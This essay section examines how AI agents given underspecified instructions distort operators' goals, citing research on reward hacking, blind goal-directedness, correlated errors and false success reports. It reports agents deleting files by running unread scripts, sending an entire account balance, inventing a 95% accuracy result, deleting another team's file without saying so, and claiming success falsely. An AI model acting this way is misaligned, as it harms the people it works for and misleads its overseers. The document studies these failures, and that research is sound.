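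## The argument that filled gaps distort an operator's objectives

Filling these gaps can also distort an operator's objectives. People often leave out the considerations that keep a goal reasonable because they seem too obvious to mention. An agent judged by whether it finishes the task will tend to sacrifice whatever the instruction omits. When it has to guess, it relies on training that reflects other people's situations, and its guesses can vary between models, wordings and runs. The result then differs from what the operator wanted, in ways that may be hard to predict.

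These four premises predict two kinds of distortion. An agent that sacrifices whatever the instruction omits, or that guesses from its training, should err in the same way each time, which is displacement. Sensitivity to wording and chance should produce errors that vary, or scatter.

Each premise also has exceptions. Many omissions are harmless because models meet a lot of unstated requirements by default. An agent gains nothing by sacrificing something that doesn't stand in its way. Training matters less when the answer is in the operator's files. And agents' guesses can be very consistent, even across models from different companies.

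The argument is most convincing when an unstated limit obstructs the task and nothing in the workspace reveals that limit. AM-BENCH tested roughly this situation, and agents completed the task as often as usual but almost always broke the limit.

### How an omission can cost more than the goal is worth

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete goal does more harm than good. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the goal she gives a machine mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. It keeps going until it can't advance the stated goal any further.

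They first prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the goal mentions.

The stated goal might be worth the sacrifice, but their main theorem gives two conditions under which it isn't. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typically the case if each further gain in an attribute is worth less compared with what is given up for it. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any outcome, however bad, the machine eventually produces one at least as bad, whichever attributes the person mentions and whatever method the machine uses.

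Suppose an office has 20 hours to divide between deciding applications and checking the decisions. The value of each activity is the natural logarithm of its hours, so halving an activity's hours always lowers its value by 0.69. The office tells its agent to get as much value as possible from deciding and doesn't mention checking.

| Hours deciding | Hours checking | Value of the stated goal | Total value |
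|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 0.69 | 3.58 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| 18 | 2 | 2.89 | 3.58 |
| 19.9 | 0.1 | 2.99 | 0.69 |
| 19.999 | 0.001 | 3.00 | −3.91 |

The agent helps at first because the office was spending too much time on checking. After the even split, it does more harm than good. The last step in the table raises the stated goal by about 0.005 and lowers the total by 4.60. The value of deciding can never exceed 3.00, but the agent can keep halving the checking time, so the total has no lower limit.

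Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in its goal. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same eventually happens if they include any other two instead.

The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and many jobs stop well before that. "Clear the backlog by Friday" has an end point, unlike "cut processing time as far as possible". Setting a minimum also helps a great deal. If the office required at least half an hour of checking, the total in the example could not fall below 2.28. Extreme harm also seems uncommon among the failures people report. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports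 of agents misbehaving, and rates the harm as negligible or minor in 78.8% and severe in 3.4%.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is for the machine to leave every unmentioned attribute as it was. Any gain on a suitably chosen stated goal is then a gain overall. This is hard because the machine would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

The other remedy is for the person to keep revising the goal to mention whatever currently matters most. This works if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to her revisions. An agent that handles 400 applications in an afternoon is too fast for a manager who reviews its work once a month.

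### Treating the instruction as evidence

The omitted-attribute result assumes that the machine takes the stated goal at face value. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes that the machine should treat the stated goal as evidence about the true one. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose a goal that produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The machine then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to possible true goals that would be served by pursuing the stated goal in those situations. The stated goal therefore provides good evidence about those situations but little about new ones.

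Suppose the shelter manager was thinking of complete forms when she wrote her instruction. She may care only about speed, or she may also want a fair hearing for people who have lost their papers. The instruction works equally well for complete forms in both cases, so it is not evidence for either. An agent that considered the two equally likely before reading the instruction should still consider them equally likely afterward.

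Now the agent receives an incomplete form. Rejecting it is worth 1 if the manager cares only about speed and −10 if she also cares about fairness, so the expected value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. Setting the form aside is worth 0, so the agent should do that.

An agent that reasons this way doesn't assume that the manager is indifferent to whatever her instruction omits, which answers the premise that it will sacrifice those things. But its prior still matters. If the agent began 95% sure that she cared only about speed, rejecting the form would have an expected value of 0.45, so it would reject it. The reasoning also requires the agent to consider her true goal possible and recognise that she wasn't thinking of incomplete forms.

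### Computer-use agents that press on

Most of the tested agents that control a whole desktop computer showed little of this caution. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, wrote 90 tasks for such agents. In 30 tasks, the instruction looks harmless but a file or message makes it harmful. In another 30, the instruction is ambiguous. In the remaining 30, the goal is contradictory or impossible, such as turning off a firewall to improve security.

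They ran nine models for up to 15 steps per task on a virtual machine. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether each agent pursued the goal without regard for safety, feasibility or context, which they call blind goal-directedness. It also judged whether the agent fully carried out the undesired action. For each question, it agreed with the majority of three human judges in 93.75% of 48 sampled runs.

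| Model | Blind pursuit, ambiguous tasks | Carried out, ambiguous tasks | Blind pursuit, all tasks | Carried out, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 56.6% | 84.4% | 54.1% |
| o4-mini | 76.6% | 60.0% | 86.6% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 20.0% | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 76.6% | 16.6% | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 56.6% | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 50.0% | 85.5% | 45.5% |
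| Computer-Use-Preview | 60.0% | 40.0% | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.3% | 36.7% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 56.7% | 46.7% | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Mean | 74.0% | 42.6% | 80.8% | 41.3% |

In one ambiguous task, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies a directory. Agents often chose one of two scripts by its name and ran it without reading it, deleting all the files. In another, GPT-4.1 had to transfer money without a clear amount or account, and it sent the entire $2,350 in the checking account.

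The two smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, did the least damage, but only because they rarely managed to finish what they started. An operator who replaced one with a more capable model that had the same tendencies would lose that protection.

The 80.8% figure doesn't describe ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues kept only tasks that reliably produced the behaviour when tried on several agents, and they told the judge to flag doubtful cases. Some of the blind pursuit also came from agents following their standard prompts, which encouraged them to continue. Most agents had instructions to try their best and not give up easily, while Computer-Use-Preview's prompt gave it full authority to act and told it not to ask for confirmation.

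Changing the prompt helped some agents more than others. Adding instructions to consider safety, feasibility and similar concerns lowered the average rate of blind pursuit from 80.8% to 65.2%. Adding a further instruction to reflect before each step lowered it to 61.4%. Claude Opus 4 improved the most, from 63.3% to 21.1%. Some agents recognised a problem and went ahead anyway. In one run, o4-mini wrote that a requested file setting was insecure, recommended a safer one and then applied the insecure one.

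### The proposal with the invented result

One of the ambiguous tasks asked the agent to make sure a proposal would be accepted. GPT-5 deleted the section on weaknesses and raised a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, although it could have polished the grammar and style instead.

How to classify this depends on what the user wanted. If she wanted acceptance by any means, the agent pursued her objective much further than an honest assistant would have. In that case g, the share of the objective that the agent delivers in the moderation argument's equation, would be higher than an ordinary assistant's.

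She more likely wanted her actual work accepted and didn't think to rule out fraud. The agent produced a proposal for work she hadn't done, so pursuing her stated goal more intensely displaced her real one, much as extra hours spent deciding left no time for checking.

The change does not count as moderation on either reading. It might reduce her chance of acceptance if a reviewer asked for the data. But one run is not enough to tell whether GPT-5 would invent a result every time (displacement) or only occasionally (scatter).

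### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish the two by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely its results spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

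Suppose the benefits office wants to cut its approval rate by 40 points.

| The agent's cuts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points every time | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 30 points, equally often | 400 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 0 or 80 points, equally often | 0 | 1,600 | 1 |

An agent that always cut approvals by 60 points would have the same scores as the first one. The scores therefore reflect how much an agent's results vary, but not whether it does too little, does too much or goes in another direction.

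Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed and compared this result with passing every test.

Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was not just because harder questions take longer. Among attempts at the same question, the longer half were more inconsistent than the shorter half, although about as accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced the inconsistency in most of them.

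As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

The results support the premise that outcomes vary from run to run, particularly on long tasks. But almost all the tasks tested had a clearly correct result, which an underspecified goal often lacks. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate in capable models trained on a poorly specified objective. A prompt that omits a limit could have a similar effect, because an agent that carries out the prompt skilfully will break the same limit each time, as the repeated runs in AM-BENCH suggest.

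All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

### How much current models differ

The choice of model can change how often an agent sacrifices the purpose of a task to finish it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

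| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Models from the same company can also differ greatly, as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon do. The exact rates are uncertain (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

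Rates also depend on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the evaluation group METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one programming benchmark. So a low score on Gray Swan's scenarios doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a housing office.

Greater ability doesn't seem to be the main cause of cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no relation between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat, and that researchers think training is responsible. This supports the premise that agents fill gaps according to their training. It also suggests that developers can reduce the problem, and the low rates at the top of the table indicate that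 they have.

An operator could try to prevent cheating by writing down the missing rule. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises. Without a rule against cheating, models cheated in 33.0% of runs. With the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean failure, they cheated in 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the stricter wording, so an operator has to test a new rule on the model that will receive it.

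### A thousand caseworkers and a thousand copies

When a large office replaces its caseworkers with copies of one agent, errors that used to cancel out may add up. Suppose 1,000 caseworkers each approve too many or too few applications, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If n is the number of workers, σ is the standard deviation of each one's error and ρ is the correlation between any two, the standard deviation of the average error is

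σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

| Correlation between workers' errors | Typical error of the office's average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 points |
| 0.5 | 7.1 points |
| 1 (identical copies) | 10 points |

Independent caseworkers are strict and lenient in different ways, so the office as a whole ends up close to its target. Identical copies of one caseworker are all strict or all lenient in the same ways, so their errors don't average out. If the correlation between workers' errors is 0.5, hiring more workers hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would average out no better than two independent ones.

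When strict and lenient decisions cancel out, the office benefits more than the applicants do. Someone wrongly refused by a strict caseworker gains nothing when a lenient one approves someone else. But if the caseworkers judge independently, that person might get a different answer by applying again, whereas identical copies of one caseworker would probably refuse again.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that agents running on the same model made highly correlated errors on forecasting questions, with an average correlation of 0.68. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated market, ten agents reached 67.6% accuracy, no better than the 70.2% a single agent reached alone.

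Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a study in which nine language-model judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. With that correlation, the average of the 1,000 workers would still err by about 6.6 points.

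These figures come from forecasts and judgements, and may not apply to an agent's actions in an office. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, also notes that two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Human caseworkers would probably find some of the same cases difficult, and they share training and office habits, so their errors would be somewhat correlated too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on correlated failures in deployed systems as limited. For now, the calculation shows what could happen in an office but doesn't estimate how often it does.

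Agents can also become more alike by seeing one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. When agents could see no earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, but after seeing a teammate's successful cheat, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A shared folder of past decisions could spread a bad shortcut through an office in the same way.

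### Which distortion an operator can correct

A consistent shift away from the operator's objectives is easier to correct, once somebody notices it, than errors that vary from copy to copy. If every copy of an agent rejects incomplete forms, the office using it can write one rule, run the same files again and see whether the rule worked. The copies all made the mistake because they behave alike, and for the same reason one rule can correct them all.

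No single rule corrects an agent that is too strict on one run and too lenient on the next, but the office can average several attempts. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 attempts reduces a standard deviation of 10 points to 2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed on science questions that averaging reduces variance in this way and leaves bias unchanged. But they note that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, which an agent usually can't undo. The shelter agent could score each application 25 times and use the average, but it couldn't average letters it had already sent.

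The office can detect random variation in the agent's decisions by running the same files twice. A consistent bias is harder to notice because each run gives the same reassuring answer. To find it, the office needs an outside comparison, such as decisions by experienced staff.

Operators may not be able to rely on an agent's own account of what it did. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on matched tasks with and without hazards in the environment. False claims of success rose from 27.4% of runs without hazards to 61.4% with several hazards, and collateral damage rose from 1.5% to 20.0%.

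The attributes left out of the objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are especially easy to miss, since an office that forgot to mention something may not be measuring it either. Even a successful correction may not last, because the next model update can change the agent's defaults again.
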